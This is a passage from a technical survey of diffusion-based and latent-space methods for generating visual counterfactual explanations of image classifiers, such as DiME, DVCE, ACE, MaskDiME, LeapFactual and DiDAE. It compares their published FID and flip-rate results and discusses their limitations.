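Dividing by √αₜ is a shortcut that avoids computing the exact gradient with respect to zₜ, which requires backpropagating through every step of the inner chain and takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead treat the clean image xₜ and zₜ as if the noising formula linked them. Under that formula, the derivative of xₜ with respect to zₜ is 1/√αₜ.

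DiME is slow because of its inner chain. It starts at step 60 of 200 and denoises all the way down at each step, so one counterfactual takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 calls to the network. If the result doesn't change the decision, DiME raises the weight of the classification loss from 8 to 10, then to 15, and starts again each time.

On the CelebA smile classifier, DiME reached an FID of 3.17, against 29.4 for DiVE, the latent search with several simultaneous edits. DiVE changed the classifier's decision in only 44.6% of cases at its published settings, so Jeanneret and colleagues also ran it with more optimisation steps. This raised its success rate to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for DiME, but also raised its FID to 36.8. Part of the FID gap arises because DiME keeps the coarse structure of the photograph throughout, while DiVE has to rebuild it from a vector.

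The method still distorts small or unusual objects. It slightly changed the shapes of pendants and hands, though neither has anything to do with smiling. The settings also transfer poorly. On the larger CelebA-HQ images, the default weights flipped only 41% of decisions, and the researchers had to strengthen the guidance to reach 97%.

### DVCE: a gradient filtered through a robust classifier

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, wanted counterfactuals for any ImageNet classifier. Their method, DVCE, drops the inner chain. Since the network predicts the noise, a single call is enough to estimate the clean image:

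x̂ₜ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂(zₜ)) / √αₜ

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise. The estimate is rougher than DiME's, but DVCE starts at step 100 of 200, so it takes about 100 guided steps and makes one estimate at each.

The next problem was the size of the gradients, which varies so much between images that no fixed weight suits them all. DVCE's adaptive parameterisation scales every gradient to length one and then multiplies by the length of the current mean. With g for the gradient of the target class's log probability and h for the gradient of the L1 distance from the factual image, the new mean is

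μ(zₜ) + Σ(zₜ) · ‖μ(zₜ)‖ · (0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · h/‖h‖)

The weights 0.1 and 0.15 then have the same influence for every image and classifier. Augustin and colleagues adapted an editing method, Blended Diffusion, as a baseline, but found no single setting of its raw weights that worked across images.

Even so, ordinary classifiers produced almost no visible change. Their gradients were still noisy on the estimated clean images, and the result resembled an adversarial change. DVCE therefore uses a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose gradients tend to point towards recognisable features. If this robust classifier's gradient lies within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise, DVCE projects it onto the edge of that 30° cone. Because the step stays close to the gradient of the classifier under study, it should still raise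 the probability of the target class.

A unit step on the edge of the cone has a component of 0.87 along the gradient of the classifier under study and 0.5 in a perpendicular direction that comes from the robust classifier. If the larger component is mostly invisible noise, the smaller one may be all that a person can see. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues ran DVCE with the robust classifier alone and got images very similar to those from standard DVCE. They concluded that a user cannot tell which features belong to the classifier under study. Their evidence consists of example images rather than a measurement, but it bears on the main purpose of an explanation, which is to show what that classifier responds to.

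Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with other methods on a robust classifier, which does not need the cone projection, so their results do not show how the methods compare on classifiers that do. DVCE had an FID of 17.6, against 27.9 for Blended Diffusion and 25.6 for a search that edits the image's pixels directly. The direct search made changes about half as large. In a user study, 20 participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's images, 48.4% of the direct search's and 38.7% of Blended Diffusion's. They rated 34.7% of DVCE's images and 52.2% of Blended Diffusion's as realistic, though an image could count as realistic without showing the target class.

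### ACE: an attack through a filter

In 2023 Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, swapped the roles of the two models. Their method, ACE, attacks the classifier in the ordinary adversarial way but places the diffusion model in front of it as a filter. The filter F adds a little noise to an image and removes it again, which also wipes out faint high-frequency patterns. With the invented hair classifier, F would block the faint pattern c, as a decoder trained on real photographs does. ACE minimises

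ℓ(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

Each of the 50 attack steps adds a low level of noise to x′, denoises it in five steps, classifies the result, and backpropagates the gradient through all five steps to the pixels of x′. The procedure takes about 500 diffusion iterations and runs 3.6 times faster than DiME. Backpropagating through the diffusion model uses memory that DiME's shortcut saves.

The attacked image usually has artefacts, and the filter may have changed the hairstyle when only a smile was intended. ACE corrects these problems in a second stage. It marks the regions where the attacked image differs most from the factual image, widens them slightly, and denoises again with RePaint. At every denoising step, RePaint replaces everything outside the marked regions with the factual image at the matching noise level, so the final image is identical to the factual image there.

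ACE lowered the FID on the CelebA smile task from DiME's 3.17 to 1.27. Many of its counterfactuals from "young" to "old" added a frown. In a follow-up test, the classifier's answer changed between photographs of a person before and after frowning. High cheekbones could also make the classifier label an unsmiling person as smiling, and red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence. These are single cases, but they test whether the explanations hold for real people, which FID cannot do.

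ACE does poorly when the classes are far apart. It deliberately uses little noise because more might change what the image shows before the attack begins. For zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, it flipped 47% of decisions with an L1 distance penalty and 81% with an L2 penalty. Schrodi and colleagues found that on ImageNet, ACE often changes the image so little that the important features are hard to identify.

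### LDCE: latent diffusion with consensus guidance

DiME, DVCE and ACE all need a diffusion model trained on images like the ones they edit, and DVCE also needs a robust classifier. Schrodi and colleagues designed LDCE to avoid both requirements. It uses large public diffusion models that work in the latent space of an autoencoder. One version, LDCE-cls, uses a model that takes an ImageNet class as input, and the other, LDCE-txt, uses a variant of Stable Diffusion, which takes text.

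At each step LDCE estimates the clean latent vector in one call, decodes it into an image, applies the classifier, and sends the gradient back through the decoder. On its own this gave blurry, unrealistic pictures. The remedy comes from the diffusion model, which can predict the noise either with the name of the target class or without it. The difference between the two predictions points towards images that the diffusion model associates with the class, so it acts as an implicit classifier. LDCE compares directions at every position i of the latent grid:

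keep gᵢ if the angle between gᵢ and (ε̂(zₜ, y′) − ε̂(zₜ))ᵢ is at most γ; otherwise set gᵢ to 0

Here g is the guidance from the classifier under study, with its sign set to match the noise predictions, and γ is a chosen threshold. In this method, called consensus guidance, the implicit classifier can only delete parts of the signal, which is the main improvement over DVCE's cone.

For a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, consensus guidance lowered the FID of LDCE-cls from 21.7 to 14.0, slightly better than DVCE's 15.1. But it also lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%, compared with 99.6% for DVCE. LDCE-txt had the same trade-off, with FID falling from 38.0 to 21.0 and the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%. LDCE ran 34% faster than DVCE but still needed its settings tuned for each dataset.

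The filter may remove the signal a developer most wants to see. If a classifier for blond hair depends on a bright background, but the diffusion model does not link the word "blond" to backgrounds, the diffusion model's gradient would tend not to match the classifier's, and the filter would remove that signal. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress features, and suggest generating several counterfactuals, since a feature missing from one may appear in another. LDCE did expose one shortcut, an age classifier's response to glasses. In a check that used a separate image editor on pictures of 100 people, adding glasses to young people shifted the output 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from old people shifted it 8.7% towards "young". But a diffusion model trained on photographs from the web has probably also learned to associate glasses with older people, so the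 filter could be expected to let this shortcut through.

LDCE's best result came from an image of a young bald eagle that ResNet-50 had labelled as a kite. The counterfactual that corrected the label gave the bird a white head and tail, which bald eagles only grow with age. Schrodi and colleagues then collected photographs of young bald eagles from the internet, and ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of them.

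### Keeping the edit in one place

A counterfactual can be valid and realistic but still explain little because too much has changed. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) show an edit that changes a classifier's prediction from jay to bulbul. It alters the bird's head, its feathers, the branch and even the copyright caption, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered. They instead fix a region R in advance and allow changes only inside it. If an edit confined to the head changes the prediction, then changing the head was enough to do so.

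Their method, RCSB, treats this as inpainting, the task of filling a hole in a picture. It uses a model that learned to go directly from images with a masked region to complete ones (an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge), so everything outside the hole is clean from the start and the classifier has real context to work with. The content of the hole is still noisy, and Sobieski and colleagues repaired the gradients one step at a time. They measured FID on about 2,000 images, illustrating the task with a zebra that had to become a sorrel horse:

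| Version, each including the ones above | FID |
|---|---|
| Gradients taken on the noisy images | 46.4 |
| Gradients taken on a one-step clean estimate | 27.5 |
| Gradients smoothed over steps with the Adam optimiser | 23.1 |
| Gradients divided by the length of the first one | 20.2 |
| Start from a partly noised original instead of an empty hole | 16.1 |

The clean estimate accounts for most of the improvement, which is consistent with DiME's results. Part of the last gain is almost automatic, because an infill that starts from the original image keeps more of it.

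Users can draw R by hand. Otherwise, RCSB computes a saliency map, adds up its values within small square cells, and selects the cells with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image, such as 10%. Restricting the edit to R supports firmer conclusions than allowing changes anywhere. But as with any counterfactual, the unchanged parts may still matter, and an edit inside R may alter colour and shape together.

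Other methods choose the region to edit during the search. FastDiME (Weng and colleagues, 2024) replaces DiME's inner chain with the one-step estimate and uses a mask to restrict the edit to pixels that have changed noticeably. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found these masks too coarse, because a scattered edit produces a scattered mask. Their method, MaskDiME, instead computes a new mask from the classifier's gradient at every step.

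It uses two masks. The larger one, Mᶻ, covers the 5 or 10% of pixels where the gradient is strongest. The smaller one, Mˣ, covers the strongest quarter or half of those. MaskDiME widens both slightly and applies them as follows:

zₜ₋₁ = Mᶻ · (guided step) + (1 − Mᶻ) · (factual image, noised to step t − 1)

xₜ₋₁ = Mˣ · (clean estimate from zₜ₋₁) + (1 − Mˣ) · (factual image)

Guo and colleagues found that with a single mask for both purposes, the classifier's gradient faded as the image neared the target class, and the terms that preserve the original outweighed it. The smaller mask puts more of the original back into xₜ₋₁, which the classifier receives at the next step, so its gradient remains useful.

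MaskDiME reuses DiME's diffusion model without further training. On 1,000 CelebA images for the smile task, it ran over 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME. The speedup over DiME is about what one would expect from replacing some 1,830 network calls with 60 steps. MaskDiME flipped the classifier's decision on every image, with an FID of 0.71 against 3.17 for DiME and 4.18 for FastDiME. In an ablation, replacing DiME's inner chain with the one-step estimate and changing nothing else gave an FID of 95.76 and a flip rate of 55.2%. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% and cut the FID to 15.94, and adding the masks reduced the FID further to 0.71.

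ImageNet separates the methods more clearly than faces do. Guo and colleagues collected these results for a ResNet-50, partly from earlier papers:

| Method | Sorrel and zebra: FID | Flip rate | Cougar and cheetah: FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 | 0.0% | 268.2 | 0.0% |
| FastDiME | 96.5 | 14.0% | 133.0 | 18.0% |
| ACE (L2) | 67.7 | 81.0% | 74.1 | 95.0% |
| LDCE-cls | 84.2 | 88.0% | 71.0 | 100.0% |
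| DVCE | 33.1 | 57.8% | 46.9 | 99.0% |
| RCSB | 8.0 | 94.7% | 17.2 | 100.0% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 99.7% | 37.4 | 100.0% |

RCSB's lead in FID is large, but the setting in the table edits only 10% of the image, and the pixels it cannot change are realistic by construction. When Sobieski and colleagues allowed edits to 30% of the image and used weaker guidance, the FID for sorrels and zebras rose to 13.0 and the flip rate to 99.7%, which is still well ahead of the methods without a fixed region.

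A small mask works well for smiles, since the evidence is around the mouth. It works much less well for a classifier that depends on the brightness of the whole background, because a mask built from the top few per cent of pixels may be too small to allow the edit that would reveal this dependence. Guo and colleagues note a related weakness on datasets with many classes, where the gradients are noisy and the masks can cover the wrong region.

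### Fewer steps: FiRe and CLEAR

MaskDiME still moves through a sequence of decreasing noise levels, from states that are easy to change but hard to control to states that are nearly finished. *FiRe* (2026) edits at only one level. It mixes 60% of the factual image with 40% noise and updates this mixture at most 15 times. After each update, a separately trained Pixel Mean Flow model predicts the clean image in one call, and the classifier's gradient on that prediction guides the next update.

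FiRe accumulates every change in the same noisy state, so it can let a region stay open to editing once it has been opened. A softer mask, recomputed each time, determines which changes appear in the image. Guidance weakens as the target class's probability approaches 0.85, and the search stops when the probability reaches that value. Without early stopping, the FID on the CelebA-HQ smile task rose from 1.98 to 3.47, while the flip rate stayed at 99.9%.

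FiRe produced 1,000 CelebA counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME and with an eighth of the arithmetic operations. It was also tested on 512 × 512 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, where the task was to remove a pacemaker that the classifier had learned to detect. Both methods flipped the classifier's decision on every image, and FiRe had an FID of 17.4, against 22.0 for MaskDiME. However, training FiRe for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. It saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images over MaskDiME, so someone who already has DiME's diffusion model would need to generate nearly 100,000 counterfactuals before the time saved matched the training time.

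CLEAR, by contrast, needs no new training. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use a public latent model trained by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity v, the direction from the current noisy state towards a natural image. This makes it easy to check whether the classifier's push u works against the generator. If u and v form an angle above 90°, CLEAR splits u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it, leaves the perpendicular part alone, and shrinks the part that opposes v by the factor 1 − β:

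β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

CLEAR removes half of the opposing part at a cosine of −0.25 and all of it at −0.5 or below. LDCE's filter is cruder because it either keeps or deletes the whole gradient at a given position. CLEAR also keeps the guidance from exceeding the velocity.

Like other latent searches, CLEAR can introduce reconstruction errors. It limits them by finishing with a step that pastes the original pixels back outside its editing mask. The full search takes 20 steps, and on CelebA-HQ, Zeng and colleagues found it 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58.1 times faster than DiME.

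The table below gives the published results for the CelebA-HQ smile task. The last column is the average number of labelled face attributes that differ between the original image and its counterfactual, as predicted by a separate network.

| Method | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 2.63 |
| LDCE-txt | 13.6 | not reported | 2.44 |
| ACE (L1) | 3.21 | 95.0% | 1.56 |
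| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 1.22 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 1.41 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 99.9% | 1.22 |

MaskDiME, CLEAR and FiRe all come from the same group at the Technical University of Denmark and differ only slightly. The speed gains are much larger than the gains in quality. Speed matters because a developer who can generate thousands of counterfactuals can look for patterns instead of relying on a few examples.

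### SCE: a smoother copy of the classifier

These methods all make the image suitable for the classifier, but local quirks of the classifier can trap or mislead a search even among realistic images. Bender and colleagues (2025) therefore also address the classifier. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) takes its gradients from a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the classifier. To make the surrogate smooth, they train it on adversarial examples and on blends of pairs of images, soften the labels so that it is never fully certain, and use activation functions without sharp corners.

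SCE then repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with the diffusion model, and apply the surrogate. Carry the gradient back and move the image a small step.
2. Undo any part of the change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same image.
3. Use RePaint to restore the regions that the edit does not need.
4. Apply the original classifier, and stop if its decision has changed by the required margin.

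ACE repaints only once, after the attack is over, which may spoil other qualities of the result. SCE repaints at every step, so the search stays within the space of sparse edits. DiME and ACE get variety by rerunning with different random noise, which may well lead to the same edit again. With SCE's lock (step 2), if the first counterfactual for a blond person darkens the hair, the second has to change the prediction in some other way. On a real classifier for blond hair, one of SCE's counterfactuals changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with men and women, which showed that the classifier also used those features.

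The clearest evidence for smoothing comes from artificial images of a square on a plain background, where the classifier had learned to rely on the background's brightness. ACE changed the classifier's decision for 3.4% of the images, FastDiME for 24.0%, DiME for 31.9% and SCE for all of them. Without the surrogate, SCE changed the decision for 2.0%. Bender and colleagues attribute the failures to plateaus and local minima in the classifier's output, similar to the plateau effect in latent searches.

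SCE has a lower flip rate than other methods on some tasks. For the CelebA smile classifier, it flipped 81.0% of decisions, while ACE, DiME and FastDiME flipped 99 to 100%. On tissue slides from the Camelyon17 dataset, it flipped 53.0%, compared with 93.0% for DiME. Bender and colleagues care less about the flip rate than about whether a flip is adversarial and whether the images help repair the classifier, and they designed their metrics and tests accordingly.

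The objection that the visible features come from the wrong network applies less to SCE's surrogate than to DVCE's robust classifier. The surrogate learns from the outputs of the classifier under study, so a shortcut in that classifier should turn up in the surrogate too, whereas DVCE's robust classifier is trained separately and may never have learned the shortcut. SCE's smoothing deliberately discards narrow quirks of the original classifier, so the method is better suited to finding broad tendencies than to explaining a decision that depended on a quirk.

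Each counterfactual requires one pass through the diffusion model per gradient step, and the same number again for repainting. SCE usually needs fewer steps than ACE because it stops as soon as the decision changes, but it needs a new surrogate for each new classifier. A successor, SCE-LITE-HQ, appeared in 2026.

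## Direct edits along concepts and latent directions

Gradient searches, with or without a diffusion model, start over for each image and may call the classifier hundreds of times. Other methods edit each image directly, either by moving its representation in a direction computed in advance or by changing a concept the user names. ECINN already took the first approach, shifting every latent vector by the same difference between class averages, but it works only for invertible classifiers.

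### One direction for a whole dataset

Many of these methods build on the diffusion autoencoder, which Preechakul and colleagues introduced in 2022. An encoder turns the image into a vector z, typically of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model trained together with the encoder takes z as an extra input while it removes noise. Running the denoising process backwards, in a deterministic form called DDIM, turns the image into a noise image x_T. Decoding z and x_T together closely reproduces the original. Most of the meaning is in z, while x_T holds details such as earrings and individual strands of hair. An edit changes z to z′ = z + αd, where d is a direction and α is the step size, and decodes z′ with the same x_T.

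In the simplest version, d is perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier fitted to the vectors z. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, find d from a single image, using only the classifier's outputs:

1. Encode one source image, add random offsets to z, and decode each result.
2. Record the classifier's score for each decoded image, and the image's LPIPS distance from the source.
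3. Train a small proxy network to predict the score and the distance from the shifted vector.
4. Compute the gradient of the proxy's output at the source image. This is the g-direction.

The proxy is differentiable even if the classifier is available only through an online service. For every other image, the method decodes evenly spaced steps along the g-direction and keeps the one that best balances score and distance.

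On CelebA-HQ, one g-direction changed the smile classifier's decision for 97.5% of images and the age classifier's for 96.0%. On chest X-rays, this share ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity. A direction that changes the decision for nearly every image may still alter different features in different images. The age direction altered one woman's skin and mouth, but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the photographs more often have moustaches.

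Sobieski and Biecek also computed age directions from five different source images. All five directions flipped about the same share of decisions, 96.4% on average, but changed faces in visibly different ways. The researchers see this variation as a source of diversity. It also means that computing one direction gives only one of several possible explanations, and a high flip rate does not show that others exist.

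For more variety, Sobieski and Biecek use the orthogonal directions in which the proxy's loss curves most. The best three flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of smile decisions. As with DiVE, orthogonal directions don't necessarily correspond to different semantic factors, and these directions all altered the cheeks and mouth, though in different ways.

They also compute a map that weights each pixel's change by the accompanying change in the classifier's score. In one example, the edit altered a hair clip and the eyes as well as the mouth, and the map kept mainly the teeth and the tip of the nose. However, all the pixels change at once along the direction, so the formula gives the same weight to two pixels that change in proportion, even if the classifier ignores one of them.

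A single direction usually mixes semantic factors. For the invented hair classifier with score 2a + b, the shortest route to the boundary changes both a and b. *DifCluE* (2025) finds several directions by clustering the encodings within each class and fitting a linear classifier to the clusters. Each edit leads to a different cluster, but a cluster may still combine factors that typically occur together.

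### LeapFactual: taking the class out and putting another in

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, replace the fixed direction with a learned flow, so that each image follows its own path. They start from a generator with a latent space, such as a VAE or StyleGAN3, and train a second network on its latent vectors by flow matching. Each training example pairs a random vector z₀, drawn from a normal distribution, with the latent vector z₁ of an image that the classifier labels c. The network receives a point between them,

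zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁ (plus a little noise)

together with t and c, and learns to predict z₁ − z₀. Following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns random vectors into latent vectors of class c. Following them backwards removes the class, because the network already receives the label and the vector at t = 0 need not store it. What remains is everything else, such as handwriting style.

A leap has two steps:

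1. Lift: follow the flow from t = 1 back to t = 0 with the current label.
2. Land: follow it forwards to t = 1 with the target label.

Suppose the latent values of one class centre on −1 and those of another on 1, and slanted handwriting adds 0.2. Ideally, the lift removes the original class's contribution, taking −0.8 to 0.2, and the landing adds the new class's contribution, giving 1.2, so the digit changes class and keeps its slant.

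A full leap replaces all the class information, which may be more than the classifier needs. LeapFactual therefore scales each movement down, for example to a tenth, and repeats the leap, using the classifier's latest label as the current one. Once the classifier assigns the target label, the lift and landing cancel out and the image stops changing. The image may then lie just inside the classifier's boundary and look atypical of the class. An optional second phase pushes it further into the class by making the landing slightly longer than the lift (1.025 versus 1 in one experiment). Cao and colleagues call the result a reliable counterfactual.

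On a version of MNIST, 98.7% of the images LeapFactual produced without its second phase received the target label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the same VAE and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the class. LeapFactual also distorted slant and stroke thickness less than either method. It needs only labels from the classifier, so a person could supply them instead. Cao and colleagues simulated this by using CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label faces as smiling or not. The share of faces with the target label rose from 70.6% after 5 leaps to 99.3% after 20.

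Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of counterfactual on photographs of galaxies. They trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, then retrained it with counterfactuals added. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. A reliable counterfactual makes a better training image because it shows what a cigar-shaped galaxy really looks like, but for the same reason it reveals less about this classifier's decision boundary.

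The flow also learns any features that correlate with a label in the data, so, like the prototype method, it may change features that the classifier does not use. Because the flow depends on the classifier's labels, each new classifier requires a new flow, though the same generator can be reused.

### Mirror-CFE: reflection in the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object that a separate encoder may represent images differently from the classifier. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the classifier's own features. A typical classifier ends in a linear layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the space of its last features z, and Mirror-CFE treats it as a mirror:

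zₖ = z − 2k · (w·z + b)/‖w‖² · w

Here w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the original point reflected across the boundary, with the two classes' probabilities swapped. For the hair classifier and an image at (2, 1), k = 0.5 gives (1.2, 0.6), the nearest counterfactual. At k = 1 the point is (0.4, 0.2), with a score of 1, as far below the threshold of 3 as the original score was above it. Decoding the points for a series of k values produces an animation from one class to the other.

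The difficult part is the decoder, since a classifier's features were never meant to be turned back into images. Chowdhury and colleagues train one with several losses. It must reconstruct real images, produce images that a discriminator takes for real, and produce images to which the classifier gives the intended probabilities. When they added an ordinary penalty on the distance from the factual image, the decoder learned to return that image with invisible noise that changed the decision. They replaced the penalty with a triangulation loss, which requires roughly

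|xₖ − x_t| / |x − xₖ| ≈ ‖zₖ − z_t‖ / ‖z − zₖ‖

for real images x_t of the target class, with a tolerance of 20%. If the features have moved halfway to those of a target image, the pixels must have moved about halfway too.

The last layer's features also lack fine detail, so the decoder receives features from earlier layers through shortcuts. A controller edits these features only in regions that a heat map marks as important for the two classes, and these regions grow as k approaches 1.

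Mirror-CFE reached the target class for 99 to 100% of test images on handwritten digits, clothing and blood cells, but the first image past the boundary was often adversarial. In two of Chowdhury and colleagues' three clothing examples and in their blood cell example, visible changes appeared only closer to k = 1. They tested for adversarial changes by blurring the images, but this did not detect the problem, since 99% of the images kept the target class. Using the classifier's own features makes the direction faithful to the classifier but does not ensure that the change is visible, and the direction still mixes factors.

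### DiDAE: one dictionary entry at a time

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues published the full version of DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), which edits images along one semantic factor at a time. Its encoder is a frozen foundation model (a large network pretrained for general use, such as CLIP). Only the diffusion decoder is trained, using the encoder's vectors, so an edit changes the foundation model's representation of the image.

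DiDAE describes each vector z with a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The coefficient cₖ measures how much of direction vₖ an image contains. Bender and colleagues build dictionaries in three ways:

- With labelled attributes, they look for perpendicular directions whose coefficients match the labels S as closely as possible. If Z holds the centred vectors of the training images, the solution comes from the singular value decomposition ZᵀS = UΣVᵀ, and the directions are the columns of UVᵀ. This is the orthogonal Procrustes method.
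- Without labels, they decompose Z itself and use the directions of greatest variance. On artificial images of a square, these separated the brightness of the square from that of the background but mixed horizontal and vertical position.
- A sparse autoencoder allows more directions than z has dimensions, on the condition that each image uses only a few. On pictures containing several three-digit numbers, switching off one coefficient removed one number and left its neighbours intact.

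The edit itself is a single addition:

z′ = z + δvₖ, with δ = c′ₖ − cₖ

The new coefficient c′ₖ determines how far the edit goes. The first version of DiDAE, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), either reversed the sign of the coefficient or changed it until a linear copy of the classifier gave exactly the opposite score. For the hair image, whose score is 2 above the threshold, the second rule gives δ = −4/(w·vₖ), where w·vₖ is the influence of direction k on the score. If that influence is only 0.01, the step is −400, far outside the range of the data.

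The full version records the smallest and largest value of each coefficient in a set of validation images and moves cₖ to one of these limits. Suppose a and b both run from −3 to 3. The two edits of the hair image then end at (−3, 1) and (2, −3), and each changes the decision through one factor. If no validation image had a background darker than −0.5, the second edit would stop at (2, −0.5) with a score of 3.5, and the classifier would still output "blond". By design, the edits go past the nearest single-factor counterfactuals, (1, 1) and (2, −1). This makes the change easy to see but doesn't show the user how small a change would have been enough. Because the limits apply to each coefficient separately, the complete vector may still be an unusual combination.

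For one image, the procedure is:

1. Encode the image to get z, and invert the decoder to get the noise that reproduces the image.
2. For each direction of interest, use a linear copy of the classifier, fitted once in the encoder's space, to decide which limit lies towards the other class.
3. Move the coefficient to that limit and decode z′ with the stored noise.

DDIM inversion loses some fine detail, so for its main results DiDAE stores the noise needed at every denoising step. Decoding an unedited z then reproduces the original image exactly. DiDAE inverts each image once for all directions, and no step needs a gradient.

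An edit that flips the linear copy may not flip the real classifier. When DiDAE ranks a dictionary over a whole dataset, it counts an edit only if the real classifier changes its decision on the decoded image and the encoder's output shows that the intended coefficient moved the right way. In one test, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to associate water jets with fireboats. The water-jet direction flipped the linear copy 444 times, and a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" flipped it 309 times. Only 92 and 4 of these flips, respectively, passed both checks. The single-image procedure omits these checks, so the user must still run the classifier on each result. When a classifier relies on two factors, editing only one often fails to flip it because the other still supports the original class.

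Bender and colleagues report speeds up to 2,000 times those of gradient-based methods. The advantage depends heavily on the data and on the competitor, as their measurements in counterfactuals per second on one graphics card show:

| Method | Artificial squares | CelebA | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion autoencoder | 57.1 | 15.6 | 1.07 |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
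| SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DiDAE's largest speedup is on the squares dataset. On tissue slides, it is about 17 times faster than SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. These figures exclude the time needed to train the decoder, but the other diffusion methods also need a generative model of similar size. For everyday photographs, Bender and colleagues provide a pretrained decoder that works with a public dictionary of 6,144 directions.

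*SCALE* (2026) applies a similar dictionary to images of cancer tissue, representing each feature vector of 1,536 numbers as a code of 12,288 coefficients. To steer an edit towards a concept, it averages the complete codes of the image tiles in which that concept is strongest. DiDAE makes a narrower edit by changing one coefficient, whereas SCALE's average also includes anything else those tiles have in common.

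### Edits through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person has named, such as "smiling" or "young", and then computes its output from them. Oueslati and colleagues put a concept bottleneck layer in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. Their method, C-VCE, encodes the image, adds noise, and predicts the concepts from the noisy version at each denoising step. The user overrides a concept, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the noise using the new value. To strengthen the edit, C-VCE exaggerates the difference between this prediction and the one without the override.

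A mask limits where the edit applies. C-VCE estimates the clean image, computes the gradient of the concept's predicted probability, and opens the places where the gradient exceeds a tenth of its maximum. Everywhere else it replaces the predicted noise with

(xₜ − √αₜ · x) / √(1 − αₜ)

Removing the noise that separates the current state from the factual image x leads back to the original. On CelebA, C-VCE's smile edits flipped 97.9% of decisions, compared with 99.8% for a latent-space version of DVCE, but changed pixels about a third less. However, the user chooses the concept, and the training labels determine what it looks like. The edit can therefore test whether a classifier responds to smiles, but it cannot reveal a response to something nobody thought to change.

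Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, go further and edit images through words, without access to the inside of the classifier. They start from a list of the objects in each image:

1. Find the image of the target class whose list is closest to that of the factual image. The distance between two objects is the length of the path between their names in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Adding or deleting an object costs its distance from the top of the hierarchy.
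2. Match the two lists at the lowest total cost, which gives a set of insertions, deletions and substitutions.
3. Put these in order, either by asking a vision-language model which edit to make next or by how often each edit occurs across the dataset.
4. Carry out one edit by masking the object and letting Stable Diffusion fill the hole. Stop if the classifier changes its decision, and otherwise make the next edit.

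Spanos and colleagues call the set of edits optimal and say that applying all of them guarantees a change of class. But the guarantee applies to the real image that the edits are meant to reach, and repeated inpainting produces a different image. On street scenes that a classifier sorts into "stop" and "move", V-CECE changed the answer of a DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, in 84.8% of cases, after an average of 5.2 edits. For this result, it ordered each image's edits by their frequency across the dataset. With the vision-language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, it succeeded in 98.1% of cases, after an average of 2.4 edits. In one scene, removing the car in front was enough to change Claude's answer, while the DenseNet's answer changed only at the sixth step, after the pavement and a building had also been removed.

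Spanos and colleagues conclude that conventional classifiers don't use concepts at a human level. The gap is large, but part of it may come from the method. Each round of inpainting adds artefacts, so a prediction that changes after many rounds may be responding to those artefacts instead of the missing objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also determined where new objects should go and what should replace deleted ones, which may make the edited scenes easier for the same model to classify as intended.

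*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) changes an image's representation along concept directions without producing a picture, which avoids artefacts and the computation needed to generate an image. However, the user cannot see what changed and has to trust that each concept is named correctly.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

A direct edit can show only what its encoder, dictionary or list of words contains. If the hair classifier also responded to earrings and the dictionary had no direction for them, every edit would leave the earrings unchanged, and the user would conclude that only hair and background mattered. A gradient search could change the earrings, but it could also produce adversarial changes.

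The training data also limit these methods. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA, C-VCE changed the classifier's prediction in only 1.3% of cases, while the latent version of DVCE changed it in 74.8%, often with visible artefacts. They count the suppressed edit as a success because it keeps the images plausible. But it is a failure for a developer who wants to know whether a classifier confuses beards with being male, because that test needs images of women with beards.

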